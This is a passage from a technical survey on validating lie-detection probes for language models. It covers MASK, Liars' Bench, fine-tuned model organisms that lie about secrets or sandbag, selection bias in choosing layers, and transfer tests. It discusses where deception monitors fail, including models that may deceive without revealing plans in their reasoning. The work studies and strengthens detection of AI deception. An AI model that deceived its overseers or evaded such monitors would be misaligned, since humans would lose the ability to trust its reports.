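Repeating a question doesn't help if the model is reacting to the wording. A model that tends to say yes to questions of a certain form would pass all five trials whenever yes is correct. Rephrasing the question guards against this, and MASK goes further with indirect questions about related details. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. It should say so when asked, and it should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the capital.

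MASK is the only one of the four that doesn't require the model to give the right answer. It compares the model's answers under pressure with its answers without pressure, so a model with a steady false belief counts as honest when it repeats the belief and as lying when it denies it. If the answers without pressure are inconsistent, MASK records "no belief" on that proposition and doesn't count the model's response as a lie. This method suits lie probes, but truth probes need items on which belief and fact agree, so their scores apply only to facts the model has learned well. The test then leaves out facts the model has only partly learned, where a user would most want a warning.

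### Whether the belief survives the lie

These filters establish what a model believes in one conversation and assume that it still believes this in another, where it says the opposite. Smith and colleagues argue that this assumption can fail. They told Google's Gemini in its system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini names itself correctly in a neutral conversation, so a filter would label "I am Qwen" as a lie. But Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, and stopped only after extensive interrogation with convincing evidence or in response to prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the identity once it was told that it could stop role-playing.

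They conclude that the plain prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its answer sincere. The comparison offers some support for this but does not settle it, because permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend, and a prompt that only states a name contains no such instruction.

Role-play is a different problem, because a model playing a character may say something it doesn't believe without trying to deceive anyone. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has to reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a story scene that described the agent's posture and facial expression. Smith and colleagues also showed Gemini MASK prompts and asked what job whoever wrote them probably had, and it very often answered AI researcher or engineer.

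To avoid this, Ren and colleagues excluded obviously fictional settings and placeholder names such as "John Doe", as well as prompts that cite "new evidence", which might change a belief. They also followed up GPT-4o's responses with a question meant to take it out of its persona, and its reports of having lied agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. They take this as confirmation that the labels capture lying. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini also left its MASK personas easily, but they see this as a sign that it treats the scenarios as unreal. Under both interpretations, the model kept its belief. The two groups disagree about whether a false statement inside a fiction is a lie, which checking the labels cannot settle.

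Researchers can also test for belief by checking whether the model relies on the false claim. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical characters, such as Darwin. They had it assert a claim the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an aether, and then told it that many experts disagree. The model defended such claims 14% of the time and reasoned from them in 35% of follow-up questions. After a more thorough kind of character training, the rates were 62% and 70%. Labels based on the original model's beliefs are therefore much more reliable after the first kind of training than after the second. The challenge is an imperfect test, though, because a model that gives in to any pushback will also abandon things it believes.

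Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes as a second measure of belief. That is reasonable for studying role-play, but it can't supply labels for validating truth probes, because the probes would then be checked against labels that came from truth probes.

### Lies that may be reflexes

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to lie about a secret they chose. They then seem to know exactly when this "model organism" lies, but Smith and colleagues object that a trained falsehood may be only a conditioned response. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, without planning to change what they think, whereas a poker player bluffs based on a guess about what the opponent will infer.

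A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to an opossum playing dead. It may have learned only to give wrong answers when it sees that name, or even that the name changes which answer is right. To find out, researchers can vary what the listener seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably learned a routine.

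If a model gives a wrong answer by reflex, a probe that misses it might still catch a real lie, and a probe that flags it might have detected only the reflex's trigger. Wrong answers can also be given openly. An early version of Harm Pressure, since revised, instructed the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained to the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt their plan, so it was probably not trying to deceive them.

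Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

| Evidence of belief | Families | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The trained behaviour appears when it should | Password Lock, Sandbagging Auditing Games, AuditBench | The makers didn't test for a belief behind the behaviour |
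| The model acts on a word, instruction or trigger that its training data never stated | Taboo, Secret Side Constraint, Soft-Trigger | The model may have learned a pattern linking inputs to outputs |
| The secret affects answers to new questions | Gender Secret | Harder tests give weaker results |

Asking the models about themselves doesn't solve the problem. Many of the organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable even when it has not been given a secret. The unmodified model gave false confessions on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and similar matters. On questions about four AuditBench behaviours it had never learned, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

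The Gender Secret family has the best evidence, and it also shows how much that evidence depends on the difficulty of the test. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to answer as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They then tested it on questions with two possible answers, the correct one depending on the user's gender. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender. Cywiński and colleagues concluded that their models had internalised their secrets and were aware of them.

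Cooney and colleagues tried questions further from the training data, such as translations in which the form of a verb depends on the user's gender. In French, a woman who went to the bakery writes "je suis allée" and a man writes "je suis allé". On these questions, the earlier female version still assumed a male user 23% of the time, and a male version from Liars' Bench did so 49% of the time. Cooney and colleagues had also trained their own organisms from Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases on average when built on Qwen 3.5 27B, and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

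Even a model that fully believed its secret wouldn't reach 100%, because many of the questions have good answers that don't depend on gender. The comparison also favours the newer models, which could reveal the assumption in either their reasoning or their answer, while the older ones could reveal it only in their answer. And some of the 49% may come from a habit of assuming that users are men, which would also explain the female version's slips.

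### The circle, and ways around it

A test set of lies can include only those that some method already exposes. A team that proves a model believes the user is a woman while denying it, for example, has already detected that lie. Cooney and colleagues call this circular. The best-hidden lies are therefore missing from the test set, and a good score is weak evidence that a probe would catch them.

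Their partial solution is to take the evidence from text that most detectors don't read. Typically, the organism's written reasoning, or chain of thought, includes both the fact that the user is female and a plan to deny knowing it. They kept only responses whose reasoning showed the belief, and applied their probes to the final answer, whose text doesn't reveal it. This selection favors detectors that read the reasoning, which is partly why the one that did scored well above the others. The probes may also benefit, since the answer's activations can draw on all the text before it.

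The reasoning may not show what the model believes either, because it was part of the fine-tuning data. A remark that the user is female could be as much of a reflex as the denial. The translation questions and other transfer tests reduce this doubt but can't remove it. Smith and colleagues add that labels taken from reasoning count a lie as honest if the reasoning doesn't mention deception. Every labelled lie then comes with explicit talk of deception, and a probe might learn to detect that talk. More capable models may also learn to deceive without writing down their plans.

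Bluffing games might make it possible to test a lie detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so Smith and colleagues propose giving one of them a lie detector and seeing whether that player wins more often. However, in a game such as werewolf, the players with a secret role have the most reason to lie, so the detector may learn to recognise the role instead of the lies.

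Others reply that a monitor can be useful without detecting belief. For the "weak hope" of Cooney and colleagues, it may be enough to show that a model organism does something harmful and that the detector helps to catch it. Von Klinski and colleagues defend their labels similarly, arguing that a falsehood exposes users to the same misinformation whatever the model's reason for writing it. This position is sound if a paper's claims don't go beyond its tests. A probe validated on harmful behaviour can support a decision to review a response, but not the claim that a model has no hidden goal, which some safety arguments depend on.

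### Supplied text and the model's own words

A label's meaning also depends on who wrote the text. Researchers can write the statements themselves, as Marks and Tegmark did with their sentences about cities. They can then give every model the same sentences, change one word at a time and balance the topics. Researchers can use supplied text to test whether a probe separates true statements from false ones as the model processes them. This can't show that the probe detects lying, because the model didn't generate the statements. Researchers need on-policy responses, which the model generates itself, to test for lying, but they then lose much of their control over wording, length and tone.

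von Klinski and colleagues make this point about the role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues, who gave their probes false statements in the user's half of the conversation. It remains unclear whether the model would have made those statements itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they scored the statements in the model's half instead, but the words were still supplied.

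On-policy text has a weakness too, because the prompt used to elicit a response can reveal whether the response is true. In the test set of von Klinski and colleagues, every false response follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the standard assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. For example, when asked whether the Moon landing took place on a film set, the model said that it did under a system prompt for a conspiracy theorist, and said that the landing was real under the standard prompt. The prompted lies in Varied Deception have a similar problem, though Cooney and colleagues used 64 different prompts to encourage honesty and 64 to encourage lying, so a probe can't rely on a single phrase.

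To remove the clue, von Klinski and colleagues made a second version in which both responses follow the same persona prompt. The false response is still one the model gave under that prompt, but the true one is now supplied text that a model playing a conspiracy theorist would be unlikely to write. Some probes that did well on the first version scored below chance on the second.

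## Choosing layer, token and probe before seeing test scores

A test is unfair if the researcher has already used the test data to design the probe, even if every label is correct. A model with 60 layers produces 60 activations for every token, and researchers have little theory to guide which one the probe should read. They therefore try several and keep the one that works best, and they make many other choices this way.

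| Choice | Typical options |
|---|---|
| Layer | Any layer of the model |
| Token | The statement's last word, its full stop, the marker that ends the model's turn, or every token of a response |
| Pooling | The mean, maximum or last value, if the probe reads several tokens |
| Classifier | Mass-mean, logistic regression or a small neural network |
| Regularization | How strongly training penalizes large weights |
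| Random seed | The probe's starting weights and the division of the data |
| Sign | Which end of the direction counts as true |
| Training data | The statements and the prompts around them |

A few choices can produce many candidate probes. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), a study of probes for insecure code, compared four kinds of pooling and three penalty strengths, or twelve probes per layer.

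Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on a pair of prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception. The wording of the pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. However, they compared only three layers, none near the input.

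### The best of many useless probes

Suppose a probe guesses at random on 100 test statements, half of them true. Its accuracy will be 50% on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. Now suppose a researcher trains such a probe at each of 60 layers and reports the best score. The highest of 60 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.32 standard errors above the mean, so the expected result is 50 + 2.32 × 5, or about 62%. A significance test that ignored the other 59 attempts would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.01.

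| Independent tries | Expected best score, 100 test items | Expected best score, 1,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 60 | 61.6% | 53.7% |

Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds its result to the same running vector. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar activations, and probes trained on them make many of the same mistakes. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.8, the best of 60 layers would score about 55% instead of 62%.

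When researchers have measured this inflation, it has usually been small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which isn't about truth, compared the best of twelve layers with a layer chosen on separate data and found average differences of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers to TruthfulQA questions. They used nested cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses the settings on one part of the data and scores them on another. Using it changed the AUROC by 0.005 for one model and by 0.026 in the opposite direction for another, about as much as the scores varied between parts of the data.

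Sometimes one layer is better than another for reasons other than luck, but researchers can't tell which without the test labels. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained and tested on instructed deception reached an accuracy of 1.000 at all five layers, so there was no basis in these scores for choosing between them. But when probes trained at the end of the prompt were tested on spontaneous deception in responses, accuracy was 0.500 at layer 20 and 0.873 at layer 35. A researcher who reports only layer 35 is therefore reporting a probe that a user without those test labels might not have chosen.

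Natarajan and colleagues measured how much this kind of hindsight can raise scores. Their standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. The probe that did best on 150 validation examples reached 0.721. Picking the best probe separately for each test set, after seeing the scores, gave 0.797, which they call an oracle result. They also split each test set in half and found that the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are not due only to chance. To get the full gain, though, a user would have to know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

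### Splitting the data

A safe procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the statements into training, validation and test sets. Keep every version of a statement together, including its negation, paraphrases and any responses to it, and divide the prompt templates in the same way.
2. Train all the candidate probes on the training set. Compute any centring or scaling from this set too.
3. Use the validation set to choose the layer, token, pooling, classifier, regularization and sign. Decide beforehand how to break ties.
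4. Score the chosen probe once on the test set. (The threshold for raising a flag must also come from other data.)
5. Repeat with several seeds and report an interval with each score.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) provides a good example of the first step. The paper studies how well auditors with different amounts of access can detect lies, using Liars' Bench responses from four language models. Each system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and each model gave 6 to 12 responses to each of 482 statements. Goyal and colleagues put 337 statements (70%) in the training set and the other 145 in the test set, and kept all responses to a statement in the same set.

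A random split of the responses would have been a much weaker test, because the probe would have been trained on other responses to almost every test statement. If a statement has six responses and one is in the test set, the chance that the other five are also there is $0.3^5$, or 0.2%.

Goyal and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings by cross-validation within the training set, again without splitting any statement across folds. They then retrained the probe on all the training responses and scored it once on the test set. They reported results for every depth they tried, so they didn't have to pick a layer.

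Goyal and colleagues split their data by statement but not by prompt, so instructions to lie appear in both sets. They acknowledge that their probes may partly detect these instructions. Cooney and colleagues avoided this overlap by tuning their detectors on 3,000 examples whose trivia questions and pool of 20 prompts were separate from those in the evaluation. They chose the layer, classifier and regularization using only these examples.

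Facts can leak between training and test sets even when the topics differ. Levinstein and Herrmann reached about 97% accuracy on capital cities, a topic they added, far above their results on most other topics. They attribute part of this to substantial overlap with the cities topic, which was in the training data.

When there are few examples, cross-validation can replace a fixed validation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for paired data that compares a model's 32 layers by their average score over five folds. The winning layer's validation score still overstates its performance, because the layer was chosen for having the highest score. *PRISM* (2026), a study of unsafe tool use, warns about this and keeps a separate final test set.

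### Seeds and intervals

A probe with 80% accuracy on 100 independent statements has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. With 1,000 statements, the interval is about 2.5 points either way. Ten responses to the same statement provide less information than ten separate statements, so resampling to compute the interval should keep all the responses to a statement together.

Goyal and colleagues ran each configuration 64 times, with eight divisions of the data and eight random starts for each division. They averaged the eight starts within each division and computed the interval from the eight averages. Treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the typical interval less than half as wide, which would have been misleading because runs on the same division share data. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, since all eight divisions draw on the same 482 statements.

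The random start usually made little difference, with a median standard deviation of 0.008 in AUROC across starts. But the standard deviation reached 0.131 for a tiny probe trained on 100 responses from Qwen, so a single run of that probe would have been almost meaningless.

The same study also shows the effect of reporting only the best run. Its contour plots give the highest test score of the 64 runs, while its line plots give the mean. For probes that saw only the text, the mean ranged from 0.777 to 0.914 across the four models, and the corresponding maxima were 0.806 and 0.932. Maxima also made access to the model's activations look less valuable. For Mistral, full access raised the mean by 0.206 but the maximum by 0.187. The paper advises reading both plots together.

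Averages can also be misleading. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, the CCS probes fell into two groups and an average would have described neither, so Farquhar and colleagues plotted the results of all 50 seeds.

Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows what it would score by chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a probe with 8,192 input features and 100 examples. It used 200 shuffles at each layer and chose the regularization again for each one. Shuffling also gives the right chance level when the classes are unequal. Here the classes had 42 and 58 examples, so always predicting the larger one would be 58% accurate. But a separate test at each layer doesn't correct for choosing the best layer. To do that, a researcher would record the highest score across all layers in each shuffle and compare the real maximum with those scores.

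### Which end means "true"

CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so researchers usually keep whichever end gives the higher accuracy. For a useless probe tested on 100 questions, this raises the expected accuracy from 50% to 54%. The CCS scores of 50% to 57% that Levinstein and Herrmann reported are therefore even less impressive than they look. Researchers can measure how much this choice adds by also picking the better end for a probe with random weights, which Farquhar and colleagues used as a baseline.

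A probe that works needs only a few labels to set its sign. If the probe is right 71% of the time, the average for CCS in the original paper, a majority vote over 11 labelled questions picks the correct sign about 93% of the time. Taking those questions from a validation set keeps the test score fair, though the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

A probe's sign can be right for one dataset and wrong for another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose 2025 deception probes many later studies reuse, built one of them from a model's activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?" According to von Klinski and colleagues, the original researchers chose this probe's sign from their results, and it is the reverse of what one would expect. On Llama 3.3 70B, von Klinski and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.196 with each answer under its own prompt and 0.655 with both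 answers under the persona prompt. Reversing the sign would change these scores to 0.804 and 0.345, so neither sign works for both tests.

The probe's sign should therefore stay the same across all test sets. Otherwise, a researcher could make any score below 0.5 look like a success by reversing the probe. For example, the standard probe in the study by Natarajan and colleagues scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, and reversing it for that part alone would raise the score to 0.626. Choosing the layer by test score can also hide a failure. Jayabahu's probes trained on conversations with allies tracked the true bit at middle layers and gave reversed answers only at later ones, so someone who chose the layer this way could have missed the reversal.

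### When the choice does little harm

Selecting on test data matters less when it works against a paper's conclusion. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the most accurate of ten probes for each dataset and layer, and they say Azaria and Mitchell kept the best of three. But Levinstein and Herrmann's main finding was that the probes failed on negated sentences, and choosing the best probe can't explain a failure. If they also picked the best of ten on the negated sentences, the other nine did no better than the 37% accuracy they reported. In initial tests, they also compared probing at the full stop with probing at the word before it, but the difference was small.

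Von Klinski and colleagues usually chose the earliest layer with the highest validation score, using data held out from each probe's training set. They made an exception for two competing probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the self-description probe and one other, for which this rule would have selected layers 4 and 5. One likely reason for the early layer in the second case is that the probe's training examples differ only in whether the prompt asks for honesty or dishonesty, which a probe can detect even at an early layer. For these two probes, they instead chose the layers that did best on a separate set of role-play examples, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done, which gave layers 22 and 36.

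This was reasonable, because it didn't use the test data and their proposed probe had to follow the stricter rule. They also published the early-layer results, which show that the exception didn't always help. For the honesty-instruction probe, moving from layer 4 to layer 22 raised the AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 when each answer was under its own prompt, but lowered it from 0.472 to 0.438 when both were under the persona prompt.

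In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose a layer, classifier and token rule by how well probes transferred between several kinds of truth, such as definitional and fictional, and then reported the same transfer scores. Most of their datasets had about 1,200 statements, so luck probably added little to those scores. Their other main result, that these probes fail on lies told to please the user, comes from data they didn't use for tuning. However, a layer chosen for transfer between factual statements may be a poor one for detecting such lies, which could exaggerate the difference between the two results.

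Readers can judge such cases only if researchers say when they made each choice. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives this information for an experiment on whether models can report changes to their own activations. For the main curves, the researchers chose the settings on two seeds and scored them on a third. But they state that they picked the fixed setting for their main analysis only after seeing all the results.

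## Testing on data unlike the training data

A probe can pass a fair test on unseen statements and still fail on statements of another kind, as Azaria and Mitchell's probes did when Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to the statements. The next check therefore tests the probe on a held-out distribution, meaning data that differ in kind from the training data. The researcher freezes the probe, including its layer and sign, and runs it on the new data.

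The new data can differ from the old in many ways. The table lists six kinds of shift, from mild to severe.

| Shift | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | Facts about cities | Facts about animals |
| Altered wording | Clean sentences | The same sentences with typos, in an odd word order or in translation |
| New task | Single facts | Sums, or summaries of news articles |
| New format | Isolated statements | A chat in which the assistant said something false a few lines earlier |
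| New kind of lie | False statements of fact | An assistant that changes its answer to please the user |
| Trained lying | A model with instructions to lie | A model fine-tuned to hide something, with no such instructions |

The tests are ordered by how much their data differs from the training data, but a bigger difference doesn't always lower a probe's score more. Some probes have worked on a completely new subject but failed when a few lines of small talk followed the false statement.

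### Reading a matrix of scores

Researchers usually report these tests as a matrix, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set. Here is an invented example with AUROC scores:

| Trained on | City facts | Sums | Lies to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| City facts | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Sums | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Lies to please | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The diagonal shows how each probe scores on new examples of the kind it was trained on. These scores are all high, so the activations contain enough information to separate the two classes in every test set. Each row shows how one probe does across the test sets, and each column shows how the different probes do on one test set. The third column has a high diagonal score and two scores near 0.5, so the activations contain information about lies to please that probes trained on facts or sums don't detect. Scores can differ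 when the training and test sets are swapped. The probe trained on lies to please gets 0.30 on city facts, which means it tends to rank them backwards, while the probe trained on city facts scores near chance on lies to please.

The average of all nine scores is 0.74, and without the diagonal it is 0.62. A reader can't tell from either average that one transfer works almost perfectly and another is reversed. In real data, the standard deception probe of Natarajan and colleagues averaged 0.689, but its individual scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Someone who deployed that probe because 0.689 seemed tolerable might be using it to detect a kind of lie that it ranks backwards.

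Chance isn't always the right comparison either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a "transfer floor", the test-set score of a classifier trained only on short word sequences from the training set. The floor is 0.35 when the classifier is trained on Marks and Tegmark's city statements and tested on their negated versions, because cues that indicate truth in the first set indicate falsehood in the second. A probe that scores 0.6 on this test has overcome a misleading cue, but if wording alone also scored 0.6, the probe might have learned nothing about truth.

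A transfer matrix also depends on which layer is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect from early layers on for single facts such as "The city of Paris is in France". They became accurate only at much later layers for sums, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." If a researcher tests transfer from facts to sums at an early layer, the probe may fail only because the model has not yet computed the sum.

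### New topics and new tasks

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known transfer test. They trained each probe on one of five sets: statements about cities, those statements with their negations, number comparisons using "larger than", comparisons using both "larger than" and "smaller than", and text that was merely likely or unlikely. They used logistic regression, mass-mean and, when the training set contained pairs of opposites, CCS. They tested every probe on all of their true/false datasets, holding out 20% of the statements for testing when the training and test sets were the same.

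In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, regardless of probing method. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'giraffe'" share almost nothing except being false, so the probes can't have succeeded by learning facts about numbers. But they may have detected likely text instead of truth, because true translations are also much more probable as text than false ones, and even probes trained on likely text did well on this set.

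Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements helped for a reason that also matters in later studies. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separate along one direction, and "smaller than" statements along roughly the opposite one. Some feature other than truth must therefore correlate positively with truth in one set and negatively in the other. A probe trained on only one set can rely on that feature. When the training data include both sets, the two correlations cancel out, and the probe has to rely on what the sets share.

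A year later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea on a larger scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a logistic-regression probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA alone. It reached 82.3% accuracy on unseen TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54.4% over eight other datasets. The mass-mean version fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Many earlier papers had trained and tested their probes on TruthfulQA, so the size of the drop casts doubt on whether those probes would work on other data.

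The researchers then gathered 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks, and tested on the eight datasets from the other three, which were sentence completion, short answers to questions, and summarization. Average accuracy rose to 69.2% for logistic regression probes and 70.5% for mass-mean probes, compared with 64.8% for asking the model directly. For Mistral-7b, the mass-mean probe reached 77.1%. The variety of training data mattered much more than the quantity, since adding tasks generally improved accuracy, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

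The averages conceal large differences here as well:

| Test set | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (short answers) | 63.9% | 58.5% |
| SciQ (short answers) | 76.9% | 82.6% |
| XSum (summaries) | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | 80.7% | 71.4% |
| All eight test sets | 69.2% | 70.5% |

The two probes were trained on the same data, and their overall scores differ by about one point. But one probe scores 12 points higher on one set of summaries, and the other scores nine points higher on another.

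The held-out tasks may also be more like the training tasks than they appear. When a dataset had no wrong answers, Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4 write convincing ones, for both training and test tasks. A probe that had learned to recognise GPT-4's style would therefore score higher on both. A stricter test would get the false answers for the held-out tasks in a different way.

### Altered wording and longer conversations

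In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements in several ways that should preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They left out free paraphrases because these are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

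Unlike in the other tests, they retrained the probes on the altered text, so their test measures whether true and false statements can still be separated at all, rather than whether an old probe still works. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes on Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as the sentences' perplexity rose, meaning that the model gave the actual words a lower probability. The decline appeared in all four datasets, though its steepness varied a lot between models. It was slight for Gemma-3 4B and steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study. Translation lowered the score sharply without raising perplexity.

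A fixed probe will rarely do better on altered text than one trained on that text, so these results are a rough upper limit for any probe of the same type. The decline may come from the model rather than the probes. When Haller and colleagues prompted the model directly about whether the statements were true, its answers got worse even faster than the probes' did. Heavy typos may make a sentence harder for the model to process, leaving less information about its truth for a probe to detect.

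Longer conversations cause a different problem. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short chats in three formats, each ending with the assistant's true or false claim. They also made longer versions in which the conversation continued after the claim. They trained linear probes on two 8-billion-parameter models and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data.

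Probes trained on plain statements worked well on the short chats and very poorly on the longer ones. Training on one of the short chat formats instead didn't solve the problem. The likely cause is that these probes use only the activation at the last token, and after some small talk that activation has less to do with the earlier claim. When Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every chat with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the chat contained truths or lies, accuracy improved greatly on the longer chats but fell slightly on some of the short ones. A phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain comes from giving all the texts the same ending.

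For each format and topic, they subtracted the group's average activation before applying the probe. This removes any overall offset between short and long chats, but it requires a batch of similar conversations, which a monitor judging a single conversation doesn't have. Researchers who centre the test data should say so, because without centring, a probe with a good direction may still put the dividing line in the wrong place.

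### New kinds of lie

The probes discussed so far had to recognise false statements in new surroundings. Ying and colleagues asked whether the same probes would also catch new kinds of lying. They assembled five kinds of truth, with roughly 1,200 statements each for four of them and 4,000 for the fifth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
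- logical, such as a valid inference from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's novels
- ethical, such as whether telling a jury the correct information is acceptable conduct

Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lie. In the first, which they call sycophantic, Llama 3.3 70B answered a science question one way when asked neutrally and another way after a user with an impressive biography stated an opinion. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user then expects falsehoods, the researchers counted the true statements as lies.

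Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on, and the probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. These probes did little better than chance on the two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The probe trained on the dishonest-person prompt did worse than chance on the five kinds of truth, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

The training labels alone could produce the score of 0.28, so it doesn't prove that the model has a separate, opposite notion of truth. That training set labels true statements as lies, so a probe that detected factual truth would learn it with the sign reversed and score near 0 on ordinary statements. A probe that had learned something unrelated would score about 0.5. A score of 0.28 suggests a mixture of the two.

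Training on all the sets together gave high scores on all of them. Ying and colleagues also found that they could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer from the similarity between its direction $w_A$ and the direction $w_B$ of a probe trained on the test set:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

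Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, so directions in which the activations hardly vary get little weight. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the two directions. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the result less surprising. If one probe classifies the test set almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow it must do well too. The formula also requires a probe trained on the test set, so it can't be used to predict how a probe will do on a kind of lie without labelled examples.

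The gap also seems to depend on how developers train the model. Probes for factual truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, before the training that turns it into a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe validated on one version of a model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

Liars' Bench covers models that lie because of a prompt and models that lie because of fine-tuning. According to Cooney and colleagues, the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and a detector that asks the model unrelated follow-up questions both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. But the settings vary widely. The standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues got the best of its ten scores, an AUROC of 0.984, in the Convincing Game setting, where the prompt plainly tells the model to lie. Readers therefore learn little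 about a probe from a paper that reports testing it on Liars' Bench without giving the separate scores.

### Lying trained into the model

In most of these tests, an instruction or some pressure in the prompt produces the lie. A model that had learned to conceal something during training would have no such prompt, and this is the case that worries safety researchers most. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors under both conditions:

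- The Apollo probe follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It learns from unfinished factual sentences that follow a prompt for honesty or for deception, and it averages its score over the response.
- The follow-up-question probe asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation where the model answers yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the response and classifies the probabilities of the answers.
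- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the tested model's reasoning and its answer.

For prompted lies, they used their Varied Deception set on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. For trained lies, they used 13 model organisms based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind invents academic citations, another does badly on maths questions in English, and another assumes that the user is a woman. Each denies its behaviour when asked. The test mixes questions about the behaviour it denies with similar questions that the model has no reason to lie about, such as whether it knows the user's hair colour.

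| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up-question probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

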